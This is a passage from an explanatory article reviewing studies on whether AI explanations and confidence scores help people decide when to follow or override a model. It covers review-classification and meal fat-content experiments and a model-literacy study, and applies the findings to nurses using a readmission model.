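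The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words from the review. The results for beer reviews were typical.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| Person who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
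| Person who also saw the words that most influenced the AI | 88% |

On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing the AI's confidence. This was true even of explanations that a researcher had written by hand.

The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. For beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of about five points when it is wrong. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same while people become much worse at catching the AI's errors.

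Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations of its answer were about 5 points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people found those reviews easy, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make them cautious.

The AI's confidence was useful because it indicated where most of its errors were. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident, but only 18 of the other 25. Someone who copied the AI on the confident half and judged the rest alone, with the usual accuracy of 82%, would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%, which is what people actually achieved. The match may be a coincidence, since people were probably less accurate than usual on the harder reviews. But some participants described such a rule, for instance accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence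 was above 85%.

No group saw the AI's answer without its confidence score, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the score helped. The pooled experiments described earlier found no significant benefit from displaying confidence. Bansal and colleagues had also corrected their AI's confidence scores on separate data, because the original scores were unreliable. Before showing nurses a confidence score, a hospital should check that the model is wrong more often when the score is low.

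### When a prediction test favours the wrong explanation

The experiment with the reviews didn't test whether people understood the AI. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the same two kinds of explanation in a comprehension test and in a decision task, to see whether the same kind would do better in both.

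Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which was correct on 75% of them, decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the comprehension test, people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, other people saw the AI's answer and judged the fat content themselves. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

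| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer (183 people) | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right (65 people) | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong (same 65) | 63% | 48% |
| Share who preferred it after the comprehension test | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred it after the decision task | 37% | 63% |

People caught more of the AI's mistakes with photographs of similar meals than with ingredient lists, but the comprehension test results did not indicate that the photographs would help. Ratings were misleading, because people who had made decisions preferred the ingredient lists.

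Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people avoid mental effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, but someone judging a meal can look at the AI's answer and skip the explanation. In a small follow-up study that fits this account, 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, and eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people in the comprehension test had. Having to talk about the explanations seems to have made them pay attention.

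The results of the two tasks differed less than the paper's title suggests. Over all 24 meals, the two kinds of explanation led to about equally accurate decisions, as they had for predictions. The difference appeared only when the AI was wrong, and each person saw just three such meals with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments, so those results are less likely to be due to chance.

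Different people did the two tasks, so the study compares ways of testing explanations but can't show whether a person who predicts an AI well also makes good decisions with it. People who saw explanations were right about 74% of the meals, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answers and 46% for those without the AI. Even the people who saw explanations did no better than the AI alone.

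### Model literacy

In *Model Literacy* (August 2026), Xia, Wu and colleagues compared individuals' knowledge with their performance. They define model literacy as a user's knowledge of how a data analysis model works and how to interpret its output. They recruited 47 university students and analysed the answers of 44, excluding those who finished unusually quickly or slowly.

The students answered questions about scatterplots that two methods produced from measurements of wines. Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the wines on new axes. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original measurements, and the axes are chosen to preserve as much of the variation between wines as possible. t-SNE arranges the wines so that similar ones sit close together, so the distance between wines far apart on the plot is a poor measure of how different they are.

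Five questions tested whether students could read a scatterplot, and they got 97% right. For each method, another five questions tested their knowledge of the model, and ten asked them to draw conclusions from its plots.

| | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on model knowledge | 68% | 71% |
| Average score on analysis | 58% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Students who knew more about a model drew better conclusions from it. Chart reading doesn't explain the difference, since nearly all of them could read the charts. The relationship was significantly stronger for PCA than for t-SNE. Xia and colleagues suggest that t-SNE is more intuitive because closeness on the plot means similarity, so people can do well with less knowledge. This explanation is questionable because one of their sample questions tests whether students know that distances on a t-SNE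 plot can mislead, and average scores were about the same for both methods.

The study can't show that knowledge caused the better analysis, because the researchers didn't control which students had it. More able or diligent students may have done better on both sets of questions. Some students were told the topics in advance and could study them, but nobody recorded how much they studied. Adjusting for who received the notice hardly changed the correlations, but doesn't account for how much they studied. The knowledge questions also came before the analysis questions for the same model, so they may have reminded students of what they needed for the analysis. A better test would be to teach the model to a randomly chosen half of the students and compare the two halves on analysis alone.

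The knowledge tests were also short and inconsistent. Their estimated reliability was 0.41 for PCA and 0.61 for t-SNE, on a scale where 1 means no random error. Random error normally keeps a test's correlation with any other measure below the square root of the test's reliability, which is 0.64 for PCA. The observed correlation of 0.65 is slightly above that limit, so either the reliability estimate is too low or the correlation is too high by chance.

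PCA and t-SNE also describe data without predicting an outcome, and the students had no recommendation to accept or reject. The students' results suggest that people need to know what a model's output means before they can reason from it, but they don't show that people who understand the output know when to overrule a prediction.

### The test that bears most directly on overrides

Of the four kinds of comprehension test described earlier, predicting the model's errors is closest to the decision a nurse makes when she considers an override. If she follows the model whenever she believes it is right and overrides it whenever she believes it is wrong, her test answers are enough to fill in the table of follows and overrides exactly. Forward simulation answers are not enough, because a nurse who calculates that a patient scores three points still has to judge whether three is too low, just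 as people who could calculate the model's price for the third bathroom still had to judge whether it was worth $350,000.

Even a nurse who predicts a model's errors well may not use that ability at work. During the test she is asked to look for mistakes, but on a busy ward she might accept the score without thinking about it. She may also know that the model is wrong without knowing the right answer. If the prediction is yes or no, the right answer is the other one, but the law school questions had four options, so people who rejected the AI's answer still had to choose among the other three.

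A hospital could reduce the first problem by testing nurses' decisions instead of asking them about errors. It would give nurses past patients' records with the model's scores and have them draw up a call list at their normal pace. Since the hospital already knows which patients returned, it could calculate how often each nurse followed correct predictions and overrode wrong ones. For some patients, the notes should include facts that the model lacks, such as a stay at another hospital.

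Forward simulation and questions about the formula would then help explain a poor result. If a nurse overrides the model for the wrong patients because she thinks it ignores heart failure, the hospital can correct that belief. If she knows the formula perfectly and still misses the model's errors, more teaching is unlikely to help, and she needs to see examples of patients the model gets wrong.
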